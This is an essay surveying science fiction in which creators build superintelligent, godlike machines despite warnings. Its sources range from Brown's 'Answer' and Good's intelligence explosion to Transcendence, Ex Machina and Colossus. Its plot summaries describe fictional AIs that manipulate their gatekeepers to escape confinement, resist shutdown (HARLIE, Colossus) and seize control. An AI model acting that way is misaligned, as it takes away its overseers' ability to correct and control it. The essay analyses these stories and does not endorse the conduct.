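# Stories of the scientist who builds a superintelligent machine and is warned that it will become a god

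## What happens in these stories?

In many science fiction stories, a scientist or engineer builds a machine far more intelligent than any human and then loses control of it. Often another character has warned that this would happen, and often that character calls the future machine a "god". Accounts of the subject usually start with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although its creature is made of flesh. The latest addition is *Artificial*, a film about the company OpenAI that opened at a festival in October 2026.

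The machine in such a story is a *superintelligence*, meaning that it far exceeds the best human minds at almost every mental task. A chess program that beats the world champion is not one, because it can only play chess.

### Fredric Brown's "Answer"

Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954) tells the whole plot in about 250 words. Dwar Ev solders the last connection of a machine with gold while a dozen television cameras broadcast the ceremony across the universe. One switch will join the computers of all ninety-six billion populated planets into a single calculator that combines the knowledge of all the galaxies. His colleague Dwar Reyn speaks briefly to the trillions watching, then tells him to throw the switch.

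Dwar Ev throws the switch, and the machine hums as lights flash along a panel miles long. He offers Dwar Reyn the honour of the first question, and Dwar Reyn asks one that no single machine has ever been able to answer: is there a God? The machine replies at once, "Yes, now there is a God." Frightened, Dwar Ev leaps for the switch. The story ends as a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

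Brown's story already contains most of what longer works do with the subject. It has a *creator*, the character whose work brings the machine into being, though Brown splits the role between a man who solders and a man who makes the speech. It also has a threshold. Anyone could call off the ceremony until the switch closes, but a moment later the metal is welded together and nobody can reverse it. In this version the machine applies the word "god" to itself, and the attempt to turn it off comes a few seconds too late.

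Brown's "Answer" has no warning. The characters are celebrating, nobody objects, and Dwar Ev becomes afraid only when he hears the reply, which makes him seem more unlucky than guilty. Longer versions usually have a *warning scene*, in which someone, such as a colleague or a stranger, tells the creator that the machine will be dangerous or will be a god. The creator goes ahead anyway, which makes the story about the creator's decision.

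Brown doesn't explain how a calculator could throw a thunderbolt out of a clear sky; the bolt is simply the proof that the reply was true. Novelists and filmmakers have to explain why the creator cannot switch the machine off. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the machine runs American defence. When its makers secretly try to take back control, it watches them and then kills enough people to make everyone obey. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, the world's telephone network becomes a mind, and by the time the engineers decide to shut down the satellites that link it, the satellites have stopped responding to commands from the ground. The famous exception is Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where the last astronaut aboard disconnects the murderous computer HAL 9000. He can do this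 because HAL controls only one spaceship and he can reach the computer's hardware.

### The joke and its imitators

Many people know the plot of "Answer" without having heard of Brown. The novelist Michael Kurland, in *The computer in science fiction*, tells it as a joke about computer geniuses whose machine replies "There is now", and remarks that the same joke takes two hours as a film and a whole book as a novel. Of his examples, *Colossus* fits the plot, but *WarGames* (1983) fits much less well, because its computer comes close to starting a nuclear war, works out that neither side can win, gives up the game, and remains an Air Force computer.

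Kurland thinks that Brown was probably the first to write such a story, but the joke itself may be older. In a book review from 2000, reproduced in *Inventing Gods*, Alwyn Scott described it as a joke that circulated widely soon after the first computers, when journalists were writing about "giant brains". In his version the answer pops out on a card. If he was right, Brown may have written down something that engineers were already telling one another. In a message kept at diyhpl.us' *Yes, now there is a god!*, someone corrects a writer who had called it an ancient joke from the days of punch cards, and says it was a famous short-short story by Brown from 1954. Scott was writing about half a century after the fact, from memory or hearsay, and the passage mentions no printed version. Brown can be credited for now because his story has a date and appeared in a book, *Angels and Spaceships*.

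Machines that turn on their makers and machines that people worship both appeared in fiction before Brown's story. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* notes that artificial brains in the early pulp magazines tended to go mad and attack their creators, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926). In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), as Kurland recounts it, the inhabitants of a distant planet depend on a helpful machine for so long that they forget how it works, treat it as a god and sacrifice young women to it. Brown seems to have added an exact moment at which the god comes into existence, when somebody closes a circuit. The same question asked a minute earlier would have had a different answer.

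Other writers soon took up the idea. SF Encyclopedia groups "Answer" with three more works in which computers become "literally Godlike": Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), Dino Buzzati's *Larger than Life* (1960) and Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966). It also lists six books, from *Colossus* to Greg Iles's *The Footprints of God* (2003), about huge computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". In an afterword to Brown's story, the editor Jim Baen recalled that he read it some years after "The Last Question" and at first thought it was the same story. On reflection, he decided that the two had the same plot but were nothing alike.

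In 1986 Raymond Leonard published *Omega*, a novel of 197 pages, according to Author Wars, in which humanity builds a supercomputer to fix all its problems. The reviewer Dave Langford complained in the magazine *White Dwarf* that it took "endless pages of dreadful portentiousness" to reach the "timeworn punchline" of Brown's one-page story, which he said every fan knew. Saving the word "god" for the last line no longer surprises readers, which may be one reason later works introduce it sooner. In *Transcendence* (2014), a member of the public uses it near the beginning, before the scientist has succeeded in making anything.

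### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

In Brown's "Answer", Dwar Ev does not know how to build a god, but his machine becomes one when he wires enough computers together. The SF Encyclopedia entry on AI calls the story a classic instance of intelligence as an emergent phenomenon, meaning that it appears by itself once a data-processing system is complex enough.

A different route to the same place comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His reasoning has three steps:

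1. Suppose there is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good calls it an "ultraintelligent machine"; "superintelligence" is now the more common word.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities. The machine would therefore be better at it than any human designer, and could design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could do the same in their turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

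Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his definition of such a machine, but his argument does not justify that certainty. The definition makes the machine a better designer than people are, but leaves open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. If each gain were smaller than the last, the machine's intelligence would grow much less dramatically than the word "explosion" suggests.

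People who quote the passage often drop the clause about docility. Both *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry in an online history of information, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* end the sentence at the "last invention". flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, which is hostile to the argument, prints the whole paragraph. Without the clause, the passage reads as a promise and loses the condition on which most of these plots depend, since a docile machine would give its creator very little trouble. Good found it curious that people so seldom raised this problem outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

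Good argued for building an ultraintelligent machine and warned about it in the same paper, a combination that few storytellers have tried. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He guessed that man would probably make "the deus ex machina in his own image", a play on the old theatre term for a god lowered into the plot by stage machinery. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Kubrick consulted him about computing and artificial intelligence while making *2001*.

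In a story, an intelligence explosion can serve the same purpose as Brown's switch. It marks the point after which the makers cannot catch up, because each machine designs the next without them. It also makes the plot easier to believe. Instead of ninety-six billion planets wired together, the story needs only one laboratory and one machine that is good enough at designing machines.

### Neighbouring stories

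Many stories about dangerous machines don't fit this pattern, often because the machines' creator never appears. When *The Matrix* (1999) begins, machines have already enslaved humanity inside a simulated world, and the hero has no inventor to argue with. Adding the creator can be enough to make a story fit. *The Terminator* (1984) is about a killer sent back in time from a war with machines, while *Terminator 2* (1991) introduces the engineer whose work will lead to that war, so other characters can try to change his mind.

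Stories in which a machine becomes conscious by accident also differ slightly from the usual pattern. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities on the Moon keep giving one computer more work, including the telephones, the air supply and the payroll, until it becomes conscious. No one set out to make a mind, so there is no creator to warn, and the computer turns out to be a good friend.

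Stories about humanlike androids have different concerns. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and the artificial people of *Blade Runner* (1982) have minds on roughly our own scale, and their stories are about whether they count as persons and what their makers owe them. *Ex Machina* (2015) is hard to classify. It fits the pattern in having a lone creator whose creation turns on him, but its android, Ava, talks her way out of a locked house rather than gaining godlike power.

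Whether the machine is hostile doesn't determine whether a story belongs to this group. Campbell's machine finally leaves its planet so that the people there will learn to look after themselves again, and Asimov's computers in "The Last Question" serve humanity to the end.

### A dated list

The works below are the ones a newcomer most needs in order to follow the rest of the subject. Some are included for a single element. For example, *Erewhon* and *Dune* are about societies that have banned such machines, and *R.U.R.* has a workforce of robots rather than a single mind.

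The last entry, Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*, is the only one in the list whose main characters are living people. Sky TG24's *Artificial di Luca Guadagnino conquista la critica al debutto a NY* (2026) dates its world premiere to 5 October 2026, at the New York Film Festival, and Movieplayer.it's *Artificial, Guadagnino sorprende con il film su OpenAI* gives its American cinema release date as 25 December. Filmweb's *Pierwsze reakcje na "Artificial" Luki Guadagnino* (2026) collected some of the first reactions, including Joshua Rothkopf's, which called the film's vision as scary as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

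| Year | Work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1818 | *Frankenstein*, novel by Mary Shelley | A young scientist makes a living creature and later refuses to make it a mate. |
| 1872 | *Erewhon*, novel by Samuel Butler | A traveller finds a country that has banned machines for fear of what they might become. |
| 1920 | *R.U.R.*, play by Karel Čapek | Manufactured workers, the first to bear the name "robots", kill almost all of humanity. |
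| 1935 | "The Machine", story by John W. Campbell | A machine that does everything for a people leaves them for their own good. |
| 1954 | "Answer", story by Fredric Brown | Two men connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. |
| 1956 | "The Last Question", story by Isaac Asimov | A line of ever greater computers works on one problem until the last of them is in effect God. |
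| 1965 | *Dune*, novel by Frank Herbert | Long after a revolt against thinking machines, making one still carries the death penalty. |
| 1966 | *Colossus*, novel by D. F. Jones (film 1970) | An American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. |
| 1967 | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", story by Harlan Ellison | A computer built for war has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures. |
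| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film by Stanley Kubrick | A ship's computer kills most of the crew before the survivor disconnects it. |
| 1972 | *When HARLIE Was One*, novel by David Gerrold | The central character is a computer that has become aware of itself. |
| 1991 | *Terminator 2*, film by James Cameron | The heroes go looking for the engineer whose work will lead to a machine war. |
| 2014 | *Transcendence*, film by Wally Pfister | A dying AI researcher's colleagues load his mind into a computer. |
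| 2026 | *Artificial*, film by Luca Guadagnino | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he is back within days. |

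## Why is the machine called a god?

Writers have used the word "god" for very different machines. The word may mean that a machine knows everything, that it wants people to worship it, or only that it has grown so far beyond people that it no longer cares about them. So a character's objection that a scientist is "building a god" is vague. Five works from 1956 to 1981 each depend on a different meaning.

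### Five kinds of god

Asimov's *The Last Question* describes a computer that ends up with complete knowledge and the power to create. In 2061 two technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone will ever be able to reverse entropy, the gradual running-down of the universe as its energy becomes unusable. They ask a huge computer called Multivac, which replies that it has insufficient data. Over the following ages people put the question to a series of greater computers and always get the same reply. Each of the later computers spends a million years or more preparing a better successor, without human help. This is the intelligence explosion that Good described nine years later, though much slower. After ten trillion years the stars are dead and the last human mind has merged with the computer, which finally works out the answer. Nobody is left to hear it, so the computer demonstrates it, beginning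 with the words "Let there be light".

Asimov never uses the word "god" in the story and relies on readers to recognise the first chapter of Genesis. The computer resembles God in starting a universe, but for almost the whole story it can't answer the question people keep asking it, and it never wants anything from them.

In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), the living human brains that run a colony ship fail, and the crew has to build a conscious machine to replace them. The ship then brings them to a habitable planet and demands that they decide how they will worship it. Worship is something people do, so it may reveal more about them than about the machine. In "The Apple", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, villagers revere a machine called Vaal because it controls their weather. Captain Kirk destroys it after it nearly destroys his ship. Vaal does not need to be superintelligent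 to be worshipped, since people have also worshipped the sun and volcanoes.

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is about cruelty. In John B. Ower's summary of the plot in *Manacle-Forged Minds*, three computers built by the Americans, Russians and Chinese for a world war become conscious, merge into a single mind called AM and destroy humanity. AM spares five people to torture for ever. Ted, the narrator, calls it "God as Daddy the Deranged", a phrase highlighted in the LitCharts study guide's *God, Humans, and Free Will*. Ower reads AM as a parody of the God of Exodus. It starves its captives and then sends them manna that tastes revolting, and it appears to them as a burning bush. Its name echoes both God's answer to Moses, "I am that I am", and Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

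AM cannot bring the dead back to life, and the plot depends on this one limit to its power. Ted and another captive, Ellen, kill the other three to end their suffering, and Ted kills Ellen before AM recovers from its surprise. AM takes revenge by turning Ted into a shapeless lump that cannot scream. Ower argues that AM envies its victims because they have bodies and can die, while it can only go on thinking. AM is as much a prisoner as Ted, unlike the God of Exodus, who lacks nothing.

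David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) treats a god as a product. HARLIE is a conscious computer whose owners doubt that he will ever make a profit. In response, he designs a far larger machine, the Graphic Omniscient Device, or G.O.D., and the company has to decide whether to pay for it. Omniscience is the machine's selling point, and nobody has to feel awe before it. HARLIE also has a private reason to want the project approved, because a company busy building his invention is less likely to switch him off.

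Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, which appeared in part in 1973 and complete in 1981, consists of lectures by a superintelligence. The Pentagon builds Golem XIV to help fight wars, but as it develops it finds military thinking inconsistent and loses interest. It talks to people about their place in evolution instead, and holds back its own development for a while so that they can still understand it. Another military computer, Honest Annie, has already developed much further. Eventually Golem stops communicating, and nobody knows why. Lem said that curiosity was the only trait Golem shared with human beings. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought the gods were similarly detached. They existed but took no interest in human affairs, so there was no point in fearing them. People would still have reason to fear a detached machine on Earth, because it might need the same land and electricity that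 they do.

### Ambition, accusation and claim

The word "god" also means different things depending on who uses it. A creator uses it to express an ambition. Old Rossum, the inventor in *R.U.R.*, wants to take God's place by making people, and HARLIE's proposal presents much the same ambition as a business plan. At that stage the god has not been built and may never work.

Opponents use the word "god" as an accusation, as a member of the public does in *Transcendence*. The accusation combines two complaints that are easy to confuse, that the scientist has taken on a power no person should have and that nobody will be able to control the machine. A humble scientist might escape the first complaint, but humility would not make the machine safer. The President in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* raises a third worry, that people will turn the machine into a god themselves once it is running.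 When an official calls the computer "he", the President jokingly tells him not to personalise it, because "the next stop is deification".

Sometimes the machine itself claims to be a god, as Brown's does in "Answer". In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a character asks a newly freed artificial mind whether it is God and gets no direct answer. In *Deus ex Machina*, Tijana Rupčić (2024) examines the video game *Galerians* (1999), in which two scientists build a computer called Dorothy, who asks why she should serve people less intelligent than herself. They explain that human beings must accept the authority of God, who created them, and that she must likewise obey her own creators. Dorothy becomes fascinated by the idea of God, but instead of obeying, she kills the scientists, makes a new race of superhuman beings and sets herself up as their god.

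Rupčić compares Dorothy with AM as it appears in a 1995 game based on Ellison's story. Dorothy openly calls herself God, while AM, in Rupčić's analysis, behaves like a god without explicitly claiming to be one. In her introduction, however, Rupčić says that both machines come to believe they are gods. In the original story, at least, "God" is Ted's word, and it is good evidence of how helpless he feels after a very long time in AM's power.

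A claim like Dorothy's would be hard to check. Arthur C. Clarke's "third law" holds that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If he was right, people could not tell from a display of power whether they were dealing with a god or with a machine they did not understand.

### Dread and attraction

In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007), the historian of religions Robert M. Geraci offers an explanation of why people so readily compare the machine to God. He starts from *The Idea of the Holy* (1917) by the German theologian Rudolf Otto. Otto used the word *numinous* for the experience central to religion, a mixture of dread and attraction that people feel before something holy.

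Otto called the frightening side of the holy the *mysterium tremendum*. The *mysterium* is the sense that the thing is "wholly other", so that human concepts do not fit it at all and further study would not help. The *tremendum* has three elements: awe, which is a shudder quite different from the fear of a snarling dog; a majesty so overpowering that people feel like nothing beside it; and an energy that acts in the world and directs events. Otto called the attractive side the *fascinans*. People are drawn to the holy because it promises them salvation. C. S. Lewis later illustrated the difference between the dread Otto described and ordinary fear. If you heard there was a tiger in the next room, you would be afraid of what it might do to you. If you heard there was a mighty spirit in the room, and believed it, you would feel wonder and a kind of shrinking, even if you expected no harm.

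Geraci was joining an argument about a real robot. Anne Foerst, resident theologian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory for much of the 1990s, had suggested that people reacted with both fear and fascination to Cog, a humanoid torso with a head and arms. Two critics, Mary Gerhart and Allen Melvin Russell, recognised Otto's idea in her suggestion but rejected the comparison. They said that Foerst had no evidence, and that nobody feels fear and fascination towards R2-D2, the cheerful robot in *Star Wars*. Geraci agreed that Foerst had offered little evidence, but thought that science fiction could supply it and that R2-D2 was an exception.

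One of Geraci's examples is Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), in which the son of the city's ruler watches an industrial accident kill workers and has a vision of the machine as Moloch, a god to whom people sacrifice children. Another is the end of Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), where machines run the world's economy for everyone's benefit and quietly remove people who distrust them from positions of influence. One character calls this horrible, another calls it wonderful, and Geraci thinks both are right. In the sequels to *Neuromancer*, the freed artificial mind has split into several beings that take on the identities of Vodou gods and reward their worshippers with knowledge and power.

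Other examples are weaker. Geraci includes the *Terminator* films because the same kind of machine tries to kill the hero in one film and protects him in the next. But a machine can be useful and dangerous without being numinous. People depend on cars and know that cars kill, but they don't regard them with holy dread. Even when the Terminator is on the hero's side, the fear it inspires is the ordinary fear of danger that Lewis illustrates with a tiger. The mixture of dread and attraction is also missing from two stories in which the machine is most like a god. Asimov's "The Last Question" has plenty of attraction, since human minds merge with the computer and gain by it, but hardly any dread. AM's captives dread the machine and aren't drawn to it at all.

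Geraci did not say that all science fiction follows Otto's pattern, and he called the reactions "peculiarly Western". He also noticed that the fictional machines differ from Otto's God because their promise of salvation never outweighs the threat. His evidence bears on Cog only indirectly, since novels and films record what writers imagined and not how visitors to a laboratory behaved. A numinous feeling, however strong, is also a fact about the person who has it rather than about the machine. Geraci mentions in a note that Otto regarded every numinous object other than the Christian God as a case of mistaken identity. Otto would presumably have accepted that the worshippers in Gibson's novels had a real numinous experience but denied that they had found a god.

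### Wiener's golem

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and a founder of cybernetics, came to the comparison from engineering in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in machines and living things. A golem, in Jewish legend, is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life. The publisher's description of the book, Penguin Random House's *God & Golem, Inc* (1966), turns the title into a question: is God to the golem as man is to machines?

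Wiener began by declining to discuss infinite power. He recalled the old riddle of whether God can make a stone so heavy that He cannot lift it. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener compared such puzzles to the trouble mathematicians get into when they treat infinity as an ordinary number. He thought "omnipotence" and "omniscience" express reverence and loosely mean very great power and very great knowledge, which an engineer can study on a smaller scale.

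He then asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil competes with God for human souls, although God made him. The contest is real only if God might lose, and if God is all-powerful and all-knowing, it is a sham and the Devil is a fool to take part.

Wiener's earthly example was a draughts (checkers) program that A. L. Samuel had written at IBM. Wiener explained how a program of this kind can learn:

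1. It gives every legal move a score, by adding up features of the resulting position such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move.
2. Some features count for more than others. The weights for three of them might be 9, 4 and 4.
3. After a number of games, the program looks back at which positions led to wins and changes the weights, perhaps to 10, 3 and 2.
4. It plays on with the new weights, so that a trick that beat it last week may fail today.

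After a day or so of this, Samuel's program could beat him fairly consistently, and it kept doing so for a considerable time. Samuel had not been much of a player, and with some instruction and practice he learned to win again. Wiener still thought the episode important, because Samuel had built everything that made the program good but had not foreseen all the habits it would acquire. If he had, he should have had no trouble beating it.

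Wiener also argued that machines can make other machines "in their own image", a power that people had tended to reserve for God and living things. By "image" he meant an operative image, which does the same job as the original whether or not it looks like it, unlike a statue, which looks like a person but can't do anything the person does. He sketched a method by which one electrical device could produce another that responded to every signal in the same way.

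A reviewer in The Harvard Crimson compared Wiener to a mountain goat leaping from peak to peak, impressive but often hard to follow, and it is a long leap from a game of draughts to the revolt of the angels. The draughts program does show, more modestly, that making something does not guarantee that you can beat it. Wiener did not want people to worship machines for that reason. Jewish Philosophy Place's *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (2012) says he was writing against "gadget worshippers". In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he warned that the future would not be a hammock in which robot slaves waited on us, and that machines would help us only by making great demands on our honesty and intelligence.

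### Would a superintelligence be a god?

The stories often move straight from "far more intelligent than us" to "a god". Whether that step works depends partly on which god they mean. The God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam is all-knowing, all-powerful, perfectly good and uncreated. Zeus had parents, other gods could trick him, and he behaved badly. A machine could much more easily meet this second standard, and Rupčić compares AM to Uranus, the Greek sky god who imprisoned his own children. LitCharts argues that intelligent machines are not gods because people made them, not the other way round. That rules out a machine being an uncreated God, but it is less decisive against the lesser kind, since the Roman Senate declared some dead emperors gods.

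A superintelligence would indeed be unpredictable, up to a point. Samuel's difficulty is a general one, because if you could foresee every move of a much better player, you could make those moves yourself and be just as good. You might still be able to predict the result. A beginner facing a chess champion can't predict the next move but can be fairly sure who will win. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goals could perhaps guess the outcome without being able to say how it would get there. Such a machine would still be quite different from the wholly other being that Otto described, although the difference might not seem large to the people who lost to it.

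Whether people could resist such a machine would depend partly on how much advantage intelligence gives in the contest. Wiener pointed out that noughts and crosses has a complete and simple theory. A player who follows it never loses, so even an omniscient God could only draw against a careful child. Wars, markets and politics give a cleverer opponent far more opportunities, so a superintelligence with money, allies or control of machinery might well be irresistible in practice. It would still need some means of acting, even if that was only persuading people to act for it. Brown's machine has a thunderbolt, but Wiener remarked that an omnipotence which has to prove itself with thunderbolts is "merely a very great strength".

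Complete knowledge does not follow from intelligence, because reasoning needs facts to work on. A superintelligence could learn more from the same evidence than people can, but it could not deduce the contents of a sealed box if nothing outside the box depended on them. Asimov's computers collect data for ten trillion years before they can answer one question. Intelligence is even further from guaranteeing omnipotence. AM controls everything around its captives but cannot raise one of them from the dead. Asimov's last computer reverses entropy because Asimov made that possible in the story, but no machine could do it, however intelligent, if the real laws of physics rule it out.

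Superhuman intelligence does not make a machine good, either. Asimov's computer is patient and helpful, AM hates everyone, and Golem XIV is occupied with other things. All three are far more intelligent than humans, and none of their stories seems to contradict itself. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes the speech in which AM measures the size of its hatred against 387.44 million miles of printed circuits. But AM hates people because they gave it a mind and no way to use it, and a less intelligent machine could have had the same grievance.

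The idea that a great enough mind would discover what is right and then do it rests on two assumptions. The first is that there are moral truths that reasoning can find, which philosophers dispute. The second is that the machine would care about those truths once it found them. This seems doubtful even if the first assumption is true, because many people know they are doing wrong and do it anyway.

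In *Galerians*, Dorothy and her creators argue about one divine attribute, the right to be obeyed, and both sides argue badly. The scientists tell her that whoever makes a mind may command it. If that were true, a superintelligence would owe obedience to its engineers, however foolish they were, and the rest of us would owe it nothing, since it did not make us. Dorothy answers that the more intelligent being should rule. But a doctor's greater knowledge only gives her patient a reason to listen to her advice, and only if he has grounds to think that she wants him to get well. He can still refuse the operation. A superintelligence that demanded worship, like Herbert's ship, might be able to punish anyone who refused. People would then have a reason to be careful about refusing, as they would with any armed stranger, but the machine would still have no right to their obedience.

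## How is the creator warned, and why does the warning fail?

Once a machine can demand obedience, as Dorothy does, it is too late to argue about whether to build it. In most of these stories somebody objects earlier, and the creator goes ahead anyway. The creators in *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina* and *Colossus* believe a good deal of what their critics say, so disbelief alone doesn't explain why they continue. Will Caster agrees that he is making a god, Nathan Bateman predicts humanity's extinction, and Charles Forbin, at least in the novel, worries about his computer before anyone switches it on.

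### A question at a lecture

Early in *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster and his wife Evelyn speak at a conference about their work on artificial intelligence. In Christianity Today's (2014) account of the scene, Evelyn promises that it will one day help to clean the earth, cure disease and end poverty. Will is less interested in the uses and talks about the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, which others call the singularity and he calls "transcendence". A young man interrupts to ask whether he wants to create his own god. Will replies, "Isn't that what man has always done?"

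Will's reply changes what it means to create a god. An unbeliever would say that people have always created gods, in the sense that they have carved statues and told stories about them. Those gods couldn't do anything to the people who made them, but Will's could if he succeeds, so the history of religion is no reason to think his project is safe. Will hears only the charge of arrogance and answers that everyone is guilty of it. He doesn't say whether anyone could control the machine, but the young man hasn't asked him that.

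PopMatters' *Religion and Biological Limits in Post-Humanity* identifies the young man as a member of RIFT, or Revolutionary Independence From Technology, and as the gunman who shoots Will shortly afterwards. At the same time, the group attacks AI laboratories across the country. Will's wound looks slight, but the bullet is radioactive and leaves him with about a month to live. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, points out that some of RIFT's members had been students of the Casters and other leading researchers. They presumably knew enough to make a detailed case against the work but took up guns instead.

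The shooting brings about what RIFT fears. Evelyn decides to save Will by loading his mind into PINN, the computer they have been developing, and their colleague Max Waters helps her. Will spends his last weeks reading the Oxford English Dictionary's words aloud while machines record his brain. Baum, who studies global catastrophes, says RIFT's methods backfire twice more. Its members break into the house to destroy the uploaded Will, so Evelyn quickly moves him onto the internet, where they can't reach him. Later they publish a video of a man whom Will has made strong enough to lift an 800-pound object. They expect the public to be horrified, but new volunteers arrive asking for the same treatment.

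### Max's advice to Evelyn

Max gives a much better warning than the gunman does. He is a friend who understands the system, and he tells Evelyn specifically that the mind in the computer may not be Will and that she should not connect it to the internet. He warns her while the machine is still confined and she can still act on his advice, but she connects it anyway.

Vice's *The Pop Singularity of ‘Transcendence’* compares the scene to the "AI box" experiment, in which one person plays a confined machine and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. People usually imagine the machine using tricks or promises. The uploaded Will hardly needs them, because his gatekeeper is his widow and wants him out. Vice criticizes the film for using love to avoid a hard problem. This seems a little unfair, because attachment is one of the more believable reasons for a gatekeeper to fail,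 and resembling someone the gatekeeper loved could help a machine escape.

Over the next two years Will builds a huge data centre near the small town of Brightwood. He purifies water, revives dying plants and heals the sick, and he links the people he has healed into a network he can act through. Locus' *The Colossus of Northern California* (2014) describes him as apparently omniscient, omnipotent, immortal and invulnerable. The questioner at the lecture was therefore right that a god of some sort was coming.

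People who object to the Casters' work are repeatedly told that "people fear what they don't understand." This is a poor reply because it explains why someone might object without addressing whether the objection is correct. RIFT kidnaps Max and eventually recruits him. By the end, Max, the FBI and even Evelyn have agreed to destroy Will with a computer virus, although this will shut down the internet and cut off electric power around the world.

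Will lets the virus in. He and Evelyn die together, the lights go out everywhere, and near the end Max finds that some of Will's microscopic machines have survived in a garden. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence [film]* argues that Will must have been complicit in his own death, since he could surely have survived an attack he expected, and that he seems to have wanted only to repair the environment. It suggests that this "persistent ambiguity" unsettled audiences and may explain the film's poor takings. Wikipedia's *Transcendence (2014 film)* records that reviewers also disliked the plot, characters and dialogue, which may be enough to explain the poor takings without the ambiguity.

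Baum thinks that whether the characters were right to destroy Will depends on how long the blackout lasts. As far as the film shows, Will makes people healthier and no less happy, so he would probably have continued to do good. If people can never restore their electronics, Baum concludes that the characters should have left him running, because humanity has lost both him and any chance of spreading beyond Earth, where civilisation can last a billion years at most. If the blackout is temporary, they were right to destroy him, because people have gained time to think and would probably take more care over the next machine.

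This argument is weakest where it relies on Will's record, because a machine that needed people's trust and labour would spend two years curing the sick just as a benevolent one would. Baum also doesn't count the network of healed people against Will, though creating it is the most alarming thing Will does. The best evidence that Will was harmless is that he accepted the virus, but people could get that evidence only after deciding to kill him.

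### "The history of gods"

Nobody sets out to warn the creator in *Ex Machina* (2015). Nathan Bateman, who runs a search engine company called Blue Book, brings Caleb Smith, a young programmer who admires him, to his remote house to test Ava, an android he has already built. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan tells Caleb that he will be at the centre of the greatest scientific event in the history of man if Ava passes. Caleb answers that a conscious machine would belong not to the history of man but to "the history of gods".

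Nathan likes Caleb's remark about the history of gods so much that he writes it down. The next time they talk, he quotes it back as "You're not a man, you're God", and he is already rehearsing how he will tell the story to the public. Caleb objects twice that he didn't say that, but Nathan ignores him. Your Film Professor treats the misquote as a sign of Nathan's god complex, because Caleb had placed him on a higher level without calling him God. The misquote also leaves out Ava. A history of gods could include her, and in Greek myth that history is largely one of children overthrowing their fathers, but Nathan's version makes him the only god.

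Later Caleb asks Nathan why he made Ava. Nathan finds the question odd and asks whether Caleb wouldn't do the same if he could. He says that strong artificial intelligence has been inevitable for decades and the only variable was when it would arrive, so he doesn't see making Ava as a decision. This is the *inevitability claim*, that someone will build the machine whatever any one person decides. Nathan expects the model after Ava to bring the singularity, and he thinks AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossil skeletons in Africa.

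Caleb responds with a line about becoming Death, the destroyer of worlds, which J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, took from Hindu scripture. This is the closest anyone comes to warning Nathan, and it has no effect. Nathan teases him for quoting again and says he knows what the atomic bomb is. Caleb doesn't press the point. He suggests another drink, because he wants Nathan to pass out so that he can steal Nathan's security card.

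In *Ex Machina*, Nathan seems to know how stories about men like him usually go. Drunk and in tears, he recites verses about how a man's past good deeds defend him, which Oppenheimer is also said to have recited shortly before the first atomic bomb test, and he calls the whole business "Promethean". But he has persuaded himself that he has no decision to make.

His own account of the work makes this hard to accept. Nathan taught Ava to read faces by secretly switching on the cameras and microphones of the world's mobile phones. He built her mind using a search engine that handles 94 per cent of internet searches, and he boasts that his competitors never understood what such data was good for. Very few people could have done the same. Someone else might have succeeded eventually, but even a ten-year delay would have given other people time to prepare. Technological progress also did not require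 him to work in secret, in a locked house, while drinking heavily.

The plainest warnings in *Ex Machina* go to Caleb. During a power cut she has caused, Ava tells him not to trust Nathan, who built her. She is right, and he believes her. On Caleb's last day, Nathan tells him that Ava may only be pretending to like him because she wants to escape. This appears to be the most accurate warning about her, but it comes too late, because Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors to open during the next power cut. Ava kills Nathan with the help of another android and leaves Caleb locked in the building.

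### Forbin's doubts

In D.F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, the creator, Charles Forbin, himself has doubts about what the machine might do. At the start of the book he tells the President that the defence computer is ready. The President is eager to activate it, and the next day he announces that he is giving Colossus command of the armed forces and cutting the military by 70 per cent, according to Speculiction's *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026).

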